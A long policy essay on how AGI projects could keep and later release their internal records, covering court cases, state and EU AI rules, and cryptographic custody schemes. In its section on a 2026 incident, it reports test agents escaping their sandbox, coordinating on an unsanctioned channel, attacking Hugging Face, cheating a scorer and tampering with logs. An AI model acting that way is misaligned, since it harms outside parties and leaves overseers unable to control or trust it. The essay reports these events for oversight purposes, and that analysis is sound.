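Leonie Brinkema, the judge in the advertising case, warned before the trial that she might presume the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google (Koenig, *Va. Ad Tech Judge Warns Google Over Chat Deletion*, 2024). In April 2025 she ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising markets (Bloomberg Government, *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*, 2025). According to Edelman's account of the litigation, the only reason courts did not draw the inference was that they had already found Google liable and did not need it.

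Google lost both cases but received no separate penalty in either for the missing chats. This makes sense for a court deciding who wins, but it gives a company little reason to keep its messages. Deleting them may save the company from losing if the surviving evidence is weak, and otherwise doesn't change the result.

Readers of an AGI project's records could make a similar presumption about a missing file. Whether that would discourage destruction depends heavily on how likely they are to notice the gap. Suppose that a leader who leaves a record of some misconduct has a 50% chance of exposure. Destroying the record cuts this to 10%, but creates a 60% chance that readers notice the gap and never learn what happened. He then gains nothing by destroying the record if readers punish the gap at least two-thirds as severely as the misconduct. If that 60% chance is instead below 40%, he benefits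 from destroying the record even if readers treat every gap as proof of guilt. The lag doesn't affect this comparison, because it reduces both penalties equally.

Missing minutes are easy to notice if the board's calendar shows that it met, but an unscheduled conversation has no calendar entry to show that a record is missing.

### What an organisation cannot avoid recording

Large organisations need records to function, which may be why Badgley and colleagues found so little damage. Diplomats in Ottawa could not carry out a policy towards Moscow without knowing what their ambassador had heard there, and training materials specified what new recruits had to report. An official whose minister has rejected her advice may also want proof that she gave it. Even MKULTRA's managers, who avoided keeping records of their plans, had to pay researchers at dozens of institutions, and someone had to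 account for the money.

Computers also create records automatically. To train a model, an AGI project has to reserve chips, start jobs and save copies of the model as it develops. Its systems can log all of this, along with the instructions that staff give to AI agents. In the opening case, even if the secretary had taken no minutes, readers could learn from access logs that the safety team had the model for two weeks, and from job logs when the model began work on its successor.

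But a project can delete logs as easily as it creates them. Google's chats were also recorded automatically, and Google's settings erased them within a day. Technical measures can make logs harder to alter or remove, but someone still has to decide at the start which logs to keep and for how long.

Logs also show more about what happened than why. They would not show that a board member had objected to the shortened test, or what reasons the others gave for overruling her. Similarly, the MKULTRA accounts showed which researchers the CIA had paid and which officials had approved the money, but not what most of the experiments found.

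The reply is weakest for decisions that a few leaders make aloud. A government department writes things down because hundreds of people need to know them, but five executives who work near each other can remember what they agreed. The chairman of the Federal Reserve could visit governors privately before a taped meeting, and a project's founders could do the same every day. As AI systems take over more of the work, fewer employees will need to be told what the leaders have decided. The leaders will still have to instruct the AI systems, probably in writing, but they can leave out their reasons.

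Someone who disagreed may still write a note to protect herself. In January 1975, two years after the MKULTRA records were destroyed, a CIA employee wrote in a memorandum that Helms had ordered the destruction and that it went ahead "over my stated objections". The memorandum is part of the evidence about Helms's role. The objector in the opening case would have the same reason to leave a note, and it would be more useful if she wrote it that evening and kept it where her colleagues could not delete it.

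## What AI developers record and disclose today

AI developers must keep some records and send others to regulators. But the main rules on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union set no date on which the public can read what a developer withheld. Outsiders have learned about developers' internal conduct from security incidents, lawsuits and reports that the developers chose to publish.

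### Retention without release

California's SB 53 (September 2025) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model. The developer may redact both documents, but must keep the redacted text for five years and has no duty to publish it afterwards. The disclosure rules do not name anyone who may read the redacted text during those five years, or require the developer to check whether its reason for the redaction still applies.

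The duty to keep the unredacted text preserves evidence that could help an investigator prove a developer broke the same law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But someone would first have to suspect the developer and have the power to demand the text. In the deterrence condition, this leaves the chance of exposure low. The legislature could have raised that chance by requiring developers to publish the text after five years unless they could justify a longer delay.

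The retention duty is also narrower than it seems, because it covers only the text a developer redacts from a published document. A transparency report needs to include only summaries of the developer's risk assessments, and leaving something out of a summary is not a redaction, so the duty doesn't require the developer to keep the full assessment. It also doesn't cover minutes of the meeting where leaders discussed that assessment.

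New York copied these provisions closely. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also allows redactions and requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years. The act is weaker than the version the legislature first passed. The governor negotiated changes before signing that version in December 2025, then signed the amendment containing the changes in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

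The original New York State Senate bill would have required developers to keep their unredacted safety protocols for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Under the amended law, a developer could discard the text it redacted while people are still using the model. The original bill would also have let the attorney general see the unredacted protocol on request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, which would have preserved much of the evidence that present laws let developers reduce to a summary.

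A developer that destroys the text early may face little risk in New York. The RAISE Act's list of punishable violations does not expressly mention failing to keep records. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the larger sum is at most 0.6% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Developers sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. By the time they put a model on the market, they must give the AI Office a report on its risks, redacted only where national security law requires it. They must also keep a detailed description of the model's design, tests and safeguards for ten years after that date. The public gets only a summary, with sensitive material removed, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

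| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must keep | Text redacted from published documents | Text redacted from published documents | Model documentation and incident records |
| For how long | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years for documentation, at least 5 for incidents |
| Who can see a full risk report | No one by right | No one by right | The AI Office |
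| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Duty to publish withheld material later | None | None | None |

In the opening case, where leaders let a model automate their research, the public would learn very little under these rules. The project keeps the model for its own use, so it would not have to publish a transparency report in either state. It would have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials would restrict access to these summaries, and both states exempt the assessment reports from public records requests. The state might learn that the project considered the risk acceptable, but not that a board member had objected.

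The EU Code comes closest to requiring a record of the meeting itself. Developers must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so they can show the AI Office, if asked, that they followed the Code. But they don't have to compile this information until the office asks, and the Code sets no separate period for keeping it. An account assembled years later would have the same weakness as an official history, because its writers would know how the decision turned out.

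New York's regulator may be able to make developers publish full incident reports after a set period, without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets it consider further publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency, and gives information about past incidents as an example. California and New York currently exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymous, aggregated information each year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

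### How the Hugging Face attack became public

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. METR (2026) investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

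The agents first exploited Artifactory, a system OpenAI used to store software. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes agents using Artifactory to communicate in May and compromising it in early July, which caused an outage. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and reach Hugging Face.

The public learned about these events at very different speeds.

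| What happened | When | When OpenAI recognised it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models reached the internet from their test environment | By late May | Late May, by one internal team | 26 August |
| Agents compromised Artifactory | Early July | 19 July | By 26 August |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Agents coordinated on a message board | 7–13 July | By 5 August | 5 August |

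Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it four days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to help cancel stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them after the attack. Hugging Face had its own logs and its own reasons to publish. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI to tell them.

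Warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face breach took about three months to become public. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also accessed other companies' systems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that the company blamed a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. OpenAI published these damaging admissions within weeks of the attack. Five years would have been far too long for other developers to wait to learn from them.

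Early accounts of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident were incomplete, so prompt publication does not remove the need to keep records. Hugging Face first reported that the attackers had reached a limited number of internal datasets and credentials. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the company's longer account of 27 July added a detailed timeline and more about what the attackers had accessed. The explanation of the motive also changed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring worked.

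It is unclear how far the incident reporting rules would cover an attack like this, because California and New York define a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The agents were being tested on hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applied.

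The EU Code has a clearer category, since developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But The Next Web notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model that did most of the work. Many of the Code's duties apply only when a developer puts a model on the market, and an AGI project could keep its most capable model in-house during the period that matters most.

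Each deadline also depends on when the developer knows enough to report. In this case, one team saw a problem in May, an alert followed in June, and the company connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only in July. The RAISE Act handles this best because its 72-hour period can begin when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Otherwise, a company could delay its report by putting off deciding whether there had been an incident. An investigator would need the internal messages and alerts to check when the period should have begun, but neither state law requires developers to keep them.

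### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let outsiders examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face before it published its own account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked on site at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's report is 37.

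*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI set the scope of the investigation as 7–13 July. The investigators could therefore report a great deal about how the agents behaved during the attack, but much less about why staff had not stopped the evaluation after the warnings in May and June. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI to explain that decision. According to the version on Redwood Research's website, the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

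The investigators also depended on OpenAI for data. They noted in an earlier draft that their records were incomplete, and the company gave them a fuller set of transcripts on 15 and 16 August, less than two weeks before publication. METR said this greatly strengthened the report. The investigators could identify the gap because they were working with the data at the time, and they could ask for more. A historian reading the same files in five years might not realise that anything was missing, and the missing transcripts might no longer exist.

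The agents also put the record at risk. They developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating. Greenblatt reports that they tried to tamper with logs as part of this effort. In the earlier cases of missing records, people destroyed files or chose not to create them. An AGI project will also have to protect its logs from the systems they record, even when no employee wants to hide anything.

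OpenAI could ask for redactions, and it also commented on the draft more generally. The investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is much better than leaving readers to guess what the company cut. Readers still cannot compare the drafts, whereas historians can now compare those of the Smyth Report. If both sides keep the drafts and OpenAI's comments, publishing them later could settle whether the company's influence mattered.

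A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that lawmakers might have to require this. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from either the models or OpenAI's employees. The employees' reasoning matters more than the models' for judging the company's leaders. Readers can learn from an account of the June alert that it did not stop the evaluation, but messages written at the time might show who saw the alert, what they thought it meant, and whether anyone proposed stopping.

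Other researchers have proposed rules for keeping this kind of evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep records such as activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Neither proposal depends on later publication, but both would make it more worthwhile by producing a better record while the events are recent.

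### Emails released through a lawsuit

A lawsuit can make a private company's records public years after the events, even if no rule sets a release date. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. OpenAI responded by publishing some of the founders' early emails, including an exchange from January 2016 that had been private for eight years. In it, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the organisation got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

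More emails appeared in court filings in November 2024. In September 2017, Sutskever and another founder, Greg Brockman, had told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI. They also questioned Altman's motives. A release rule is supposed to preserve doubts like these, which became public about seven years later.

The emails became public too late to inform debate about the decisions they concerned. By then, OpenAI had created a profit-making arm, in 2019, and become one of the world's leading AI developers. The emails also give little evidence about deterrence, because the people who wrote them had no particular reason to expect publication, which may be why they wrote so frankly.

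Litigation also discloses records selectively. Each side looks for passages that help its case, and a judge decides what the other side must hand over. The founders' emails came out because a very wealthy man who had received many of them fell out with his former colleagues and sued. If the leaders of an AGI project stay on good terms, or settle their disputes privately, nobody may have both the standing and the money to obtain the minutes.

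### Proposals to publish sooner

Most proposals for AGI transparency aim to tell people what a project is doing while they can still influence it. In an AI Futures Project essay against training AGI in secret, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that the public hears of a new capability three to nine months late. The Hugging Face attack fits the lower end of this range, since staff saw models escaping their test environment in late May and the public learned of it three months later. But the attack probably hastened that disclosure, and one incident cannot confirm a general estimate.

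Kokotajlo once thought openness would do harm by intensifying the race to build AGI. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would probably learn what was happening from its spies. The AI Futures Project essay points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. This is a good reason to distrust secrecy that keeps information only from the public, but a weaker reason to distrust secrecy about technical details, since the Smyth Report was useful to Soviet engineers even though Soviet spies had already obtained some of the bomb's secrets.

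The essay suggests that chief executives should publicly promise not to build AGI in secret. Companies would then commit themselves to specific disclosures:

- When a model reaches a set score on certain benchmarks, the company starts publishing its best internal results.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get closely monitored access to the models the company uses internally.
- The company publishes a safety case, its argument that the systems are not endangering the public, and keeps it up to date.
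- Employees can criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission.

The first of these uses an event trigger, which would work much faster than a five-year release date. However, the company runs the benchmarks and could delay disclosure by not testing its newest model. An outside evaluator with access to the model could make that harder. Kokotajlo is less confident in his policy recommendations than in his argument against secrecy.

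The AI Futures Project published a more detailed plan, AI 2040, in July 2026. It assumes that the United States and China have agreed to slow AI development and need to verify that neither is cheating. It treats the delay before outsiders learn about experiments and training runs as one of the main choices facing a project, and favors almost no delay. The table compares the three options that would still allow new training runs. The last column gives the group's "very rough" guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak.

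| Option | What outsiders can learn | Can the public check the safety case? | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, code and documents | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports from auditors | Partly, depending on the redactions | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing about the research | No | 14% |

Under total research transparency, the datacentres where researchers develop new models would hold two internal databases. One would contain the model weights and some training data, and no human could view it directly. The other would contain nearly everything else, including code and the AI systems' written reasoning, and anyone could request information from it. A limit of about one megabyte per second on all outgoing data would make it hard to smuggle out the weights, because sending a one-terabyte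 model would use the entire allowance for nearly 12 days. Everything sent out would also go into a public database.

Filtered transparency would keep researchers and computers behind a security boundary, with American and Chinese auditors inside. Researchers could still go home with what they remembered, which is the main reason the group expects nearly half of algorithmic progress to leak. Algorithmic security would stop this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communications. Going by the group's guesses, letting researchers leave reduces secrecy by 33 percentage points, and opening the research to everyone reduces it by another 20.

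AI 2040 would accept that extra loss because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret rival projects. If only the companies and a few officials can see the evidence, the government has to rely on experts who work for the companies it is regulating. This argument depends less on the leakage guesses than it may appear to. A reader who doubled the estimate for algorithmic security could still prefer openness, while one who feared a secret project more than careless government regulation could accept every figure and choose the strictest option. The group says it lacks security expertise and invites specialists to make their own forecasts, including of how quickly the algorithms would leak.

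A project loses little by publishing an algorithm in the third year if rivals obtain most of its value within a year, but it gives more away if the leaks take a decade. The estimates of 67%, 47% and 14% have no dates attached, so they don't show which case applies.

A long lag would remove some of the benefits of immediate transparency. AI 2040 argues that companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if competitors could copy them at once. Its example is AI systems that reason in a form people cannot read. A company might develop these because it fears that a rival will do so first, but it could hold off if it saw that no rival was trying. Records released after five years would not give it that reassurance, and a company with a one-year lead could exploit it fully before publishing.

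Another benefit of public logs could survive a delay in their release. According to the plan, cheating would be risky if anyone could analyse the logs, because a cheat could not predict what the public would look for. Leaders whose logs will open later face a similar uncertainty, and future readers may have much better AI tools for searching them. Better tools could make exposure more likely as the delay grows, which would offset some of the discounting in the deterrence condition, but only if the logs survived in full.

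A company that adopted total research transparency alone would give its algorithms to competitors who published nothing in return, which is why the plan relies on an international agreement. A single company could more easily promise to release its board minutes after a delay, because doing so would reduce its commercial lead much less.

Two of the proposals discussed earlier rely more on checks inside the project, such as the board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design that approves new training runs. Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends that developers check their systems for secret loyalties and prevent a small group from having sole access to the most powerful ones. Unlike later publication, these checks could stop a decision before it does harm, but they depend on people whom the leaders may be able to replace.

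None of these proposals centres on a fixed date for opening a project's closed records. Kokotajlo wants outsiders to examine a company's models and safety case while the work is going on, AI 2040 favours publishing nearly all research immediately, and the other two mainly give certain people access or authority inside the project. A release date would be compatible with all of them. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would already produce approvals, dissents and test reports, so a project that adopted her design would only have to decide when other people could read them.

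## How a release rule for an AGI project could be built

No AI developer is known to have promised to open its closed records on a fixed date, so there is no working rule to copy. Archivists, cryptographers and software companies have tried most of the necessary parts separately. The combination proposed here is untested, and its time periods and thresholds are judgements.

### What the project has to write down

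A project could tape whole meetings, keep minutes, or write a short account of each decision. Tapes are the hardest to slant, but the Fed's experience suggests that people who know they are being taped read from scripts, and leaders can talk outside the meeting. Minutes discourage candour less, but the leaders usually approve the text.

A one-page decision record would state what the leaders decided, what evidence they had, how each of them voted and any objections. The main advantage of requiring this record is that software can enforce the requirement. The system that schedules jobs on the project's computers could block a large training run, or any expansion of a model's permissions, until someone entered the number of a decision record. The leaders could still make the decision informally, but they would have to file a record before acting on it.

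This works only for decisions that involve running a job on the machines. Misleading a regulator or skipping a test doesn't, so for those choices the project depends on someone objecting in writing. Hastings-Woodhouse wants her dissent channel to resolve concerns as well as collect them, so it would produce answers as well as objections. Objectors should also be able to send a copy straight to the custodians, because otherwise their accounts pass through the people they are criticising. Leaders may respond by telling their staff less, which is a reason to limit the formal record to a short list of major decisions.

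The project can later prove that it has not rewritten a record if it publishes a cryptographic commitment to the record on the day the record is made. The commitment can be made with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code and always gives the same code for the same text. A toy version multiplies each letter's number in the alphabet by its position among the phrase's letters, then adds up the results. "TWO WEEKS" comes to 487 and "SIX WEEKS" to 485. If the project publishes 487 today, and in five years releases minutes saying that the safety team had six weeks with the model, any reader can do the sum and see that the text has changed.

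It would be easy to invent another phrase that adds up to 487. Real hash functions give much longer codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches one. Three refinements make them more useful for an archive:

- The project adds a long random number to each text before hashing it, and releases the number with the record. Otherwise a rival who suspects that a record says either "approved" or "refused" can hash both words and compare.
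- It hashes each paragraph separately, so that readers of a redacted copy can still check the paragraphs they get.
- It includes the previous day's code in each day's text, so that removing a page breaks the sequence.

Someone outside the project should also record the date. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes an agent who signs the code together with the current time. If the agent is honest, the project can't backdate a document.

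### Who holds the records

An AGI project could keep its own records, since its staff know them best and can guard them well, but its leaders could delete them. A national archive will probably outlast any company, although it may answer to a president who is in on the project's secrets. A university or law firm is more independent, but one court order or burglary could defeat its protections. Giving complete copies to seven institutions protects against loss, but spies could get everything by breaking into any one of them.

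A better way to spread the risk, taken from cryptography, is to encrypt the archive, store copies of it in many places, and divide only the key. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide the key so that a chosen number of pieces is enough to reconstruct it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

In the simplest case, recovering the key takes two pieces. Suppose the key is 5. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and gives three custodians its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two custodians can redraw the line and read off the 5. One custodian has only one point, and lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. To require four custodians out of seven, the project uses a curve of the form y = key + ax + bx² + cx³, which takes four points to determine. Real systems use remainders after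 division by a large prime, so that three pieces do not narrow down the possible keys.

With a threshold of four out of seven, four custodians can still open the archive if the other three lose their pieces. Thieves who then copied three of the remaining pieces could not open it. Any four custodians can also open the archive early or, by refusing to take part, keep it shut. Raising the threshold to six would make an early leak harder but would let any two custodians block release.

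Requiring every key holder to take part is risky because one lost key can block the release. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul an online election because the count needed all three trustees and one had lost his key, even though they were among the world's leading experts on keys. For the new vote, the association required only two of the three trustees, accepting the risk that two could collude.

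The operators of the internet's address system have used divided custody for years. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires five of seven pieces to recover the keys that protect the system's master signing key. According to the transcript of ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop* (2021), seven of the system's 21 trusted community representatives hold recovery pieces, and the other 14 take turns at signing ceremonies, which are held roughly every quarter. An AGI archive would also benefit from regular practice. If it released something small every few months, the custodians would discover a lost piece long before the important files were due.

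Over a long lag, custodians will retire or die. Shamir points out that the project can issue new pieces without changing the key, by drawing a new curve that meets the axis at the same point. Pieces stolen before the change do not combine with later ones. In his simple scheme, however, whoever draws the new curve has to know the key, so each renewal briefly exposes it to theft.

### How quickly secrets lose their value

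The delay before a technical record is released should depend on how long rivals would need to achieve the same result without it. The best available measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed models, which people can use only through their developer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

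If outsiders can match a model in four months, the methods behind it cannot give its developer an advantage for much longer than that. But the true gap may be wider. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, puts it at roughly three to seven months on the same index since the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 came out, and warns that standardised tests give an incomplete picture. The analysis *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

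Epoch's comparison begins when the public can see a model, so a secret project would also have a head start, which the AI Futures Project guesses is three to nine months. Adding the low end to Epoch's four months, and the high end to double that figure, gives a range of seven to 17 months. A lag of 18 months should therefore be long enough for most training methods and for the strategy that a board discussed.

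This inference has two weak points. Open developers may match a closed model partly by training on its answers, which they could not do with a model used only inside the project. The gap could also widen quickly once a project used AI to automate its research. The project should therefore review the 18-month figure every year and apply any change only to new records.

The argument does not extend to model weights. Another laboratory may be able to train an equally capable model four months later, but doing so takes chips, money and skilled staff. Publishing the weights would give the capability to people who have none of these, and could not be undone. An index of general capability is also weak evidence of whether a particular model is unusually good at designing pathogens.

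In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the delay was to last two weeks, during which selected security partners would have access. Two weeks may be enough time to test and strengthen safeguards, but the delay does not make the model any less capable.

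The release date for a cyber finding should depend on how soon users install the fix, not on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight model it tested in 2026 trailed the leading closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from an earlier gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for a newer model. These figures show how soon attackers may be able to find a flaw themselves. Dangerous biological findings may have to wait far longer, because a vaccine or treatment can take years to develop.

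### Dates and events

If a release rule uses a fixed date, anyone can tell whether the date has passed, and nobody at the project can stop it from arriving. But secrets will sometimes stop mattering earlier or later than a date chosen in advance. An event, such as the release of a software fix, can be a more accurate trigger. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the browser maker ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

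Anthropic finds that AI has largely removed the need for scarce expertise in working out an attack from a published fix. The lag between a fix's publication and its installation therefore matters more than it used to, and release should wait until most users have installed the fix.

Besides keeping a model in-house or leaving it untested, a project can postpone an event by interpreting its terms loosely. If instructions are released when a model is retired, the project can leave one copy running for a single customer. It can also affect how often an event occurs by choosing how to define it. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A project that expanded its effective compute 64-fold would have to test six times under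 the strictest of these rules and only twice under the loosest.

For records about the leaders' own conduct, the rule can prevent this by also setting a latest release date, so that the records open on that date or when the event occurs, whichever comes first. Dangerous technical details should stay closed, whatever the date, until someone independent confirms that the danger has passed.

### Computation as a calendar

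Rivest and colleagues also looked for a way to manage without custodians. Their time-lock puzzle hides the key behind a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers would finish no sooner than one. With very small numbers, it works like this:

1. The project multiplies two secret primes, say 7 and 11, and publishes the product, 77.
2. It sets the number of steps, say six. Each step squares the previous result and keeps the remainder after division by 77. Starting from 2, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.
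3. It adds the last result to the key. If the key is 30, it publishes 46.
4. It destroys the primes.

A solver has to do all six squarings to get 16, then subtract 16 from 46 to find the key. The project could take a shortcut because it knew the primes. Six squarings raise 2 to the power of 64, but with this product the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the project only had to calculate 2 to the power of 4. In practice, the primes are hundreds of digits long, and no known method recovers them from their product in a reasonable time.

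To work out how many squarings a puzzle needs, the project multiplies the lag it wants, in seconds, by the number of squarings a computer can do each second. It therefore has to predict how fast future computers will be. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he meant to last 35 years. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) records that Bernard Fabrot solved it on 15 April 2019, 20 years after it was set.

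Fabrot had used an ordinary processor for just over three years. A second team, using specialised hardware, finished on 10 May after two months of computing. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* quotes Rivest as saying that the resources needed for a squaring had fallen "by much more than I predicted". He set a replacement puzzle that should last at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*. Prediction would be even harder for an AGI project, because its own systems might design faster chips.

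A time-lock puzzle can also release its contents late. Rivest and colleagues note that a ten-year puzzle needs a computer working on it for ten years, so if nobody starts for five years, the answer comes about fifteen years after the puzzle was made. They thought puzzles were best suited to delays of less than a month, and preferred trusted agents where the timing had to be precise.

*tlock* (2023) replaces the long calculation with a network of organisations, the League of Entropy, which jointly publishes a new key at regular intervals. A project could encrypt a file today so that only a key due in five years would open it. A talk hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, explains that the design treats each member as potentially malicious, so no single organisation has to be trustworthy. However, the network must keep running until the key is due. drand (2023), the underlying service, launched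 time-lock encryption in March 2023 on a network it has since deprecated in favour of another. A file locked to a key that the old network was due to publish in 2028 might never open.

None of these devices proves that a record is true or complete. A hash shows that a text existed on a certain day and has not changed since, but every sentence in it could still be false. Divided keys and time-locks only control who can read a file and when. As Rivest and colleagues observed, the locked message "could be junk", and nobody would know until it was opened.

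### Extensions and interim readers

Someone has to decide whether a record may stay closed past its date, and leaders and government agencies both tend to prolong secrecy. Decision records, which need no technical detail, should therefore have an absolute limit on how long they can stay closed. Aftergood points out that such a limit also ends the repeated review of the same partly redacted documents.

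A small outside panel could decide whether to release everything else. The project would have to propose the exact words to withhold, and the panel would publish the number of passages withheld, the grounds and a new release date. If the panel missed its deadline, the record would become public. The panel's members may need to rely on the project's own experts to explain why a passage is dangerous, so at least one member should be able to judge that unaided.

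Dangerous biological and cyber details would stay closed unless the panel voted to release them. Leaders could exploit this by filing embarrassing records among the dangerous ones. Random checks would help guard against this with little effort. If a tenth of the closed files were misfiled, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one, and the panel could then order a full review.

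Interim readers see records before the public does, and may be able to stop a mistake in time. Hastings-Woodhouse would send reports of dangerous capabilities to the board, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. All of these readers work for the project or for the government that runs it. An outside inspector would be more independent, but staff who expect one to read their arguments next week may speak as cautiously as if the public were reading them.

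Limiting the inspector's role would reduce that drawback. The inspector could check that each decision record exists, makes sense and matches its published hash and the computer logs, then read the discussion only if a check failed. These checks would also catch a project that had sealed meaningless records. The inspector should report problems to the board and the regulator, who have the authority to act.

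### Penalties for breaking the rule

A fine of a few million dollars means little to a company with billions in revenue, and leaders would discount a penalty that begins only when the archive opens, as described in the deterrence condition. The most immediate sanction would be to block new large training runs whenever the inspector found a record missing, which leaders would feel within days. But a pause would benefit rivals, and a hostile employee could delete a file to cause one, so the project should have perhaps two weeks to restore the record from a copy.

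The project could also place part of each leader's yearly pay with an outside trustee until that year's records had opened in full. Leaders who cared nothing for their reputations would then still have money to lose. This would work better on executives than on a founder who was already a billionaire, and not at all on someone powerful enough to take over the trustee. The rule would also need penalties for custodians who leaked records early, with an exception for anyone who reported a crime or an imminent danger to a regulator.

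### A worked schedule

| Record | When it opens | Custodian | Interim reader | Permitted exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board minutes | Decision, reasons and number of objections after 18 months; discussion and names after 5 years | Seven institutions, any four of which can open them | Outside inspector, within a week | After 18 months, none; after 5 years, exact words that reveal a dangerous method or an intelligence source |
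| Safety tests | Scores after 6 months; methods after 18 months; security flaws 6 months after most users install a fix; biological dangers only if the panel agrees | The same seven, with dangerous details in a separate secure store | Internal auditors and outside evaluators, immediately | Dangerous details, which the panel reviews every 2 years |
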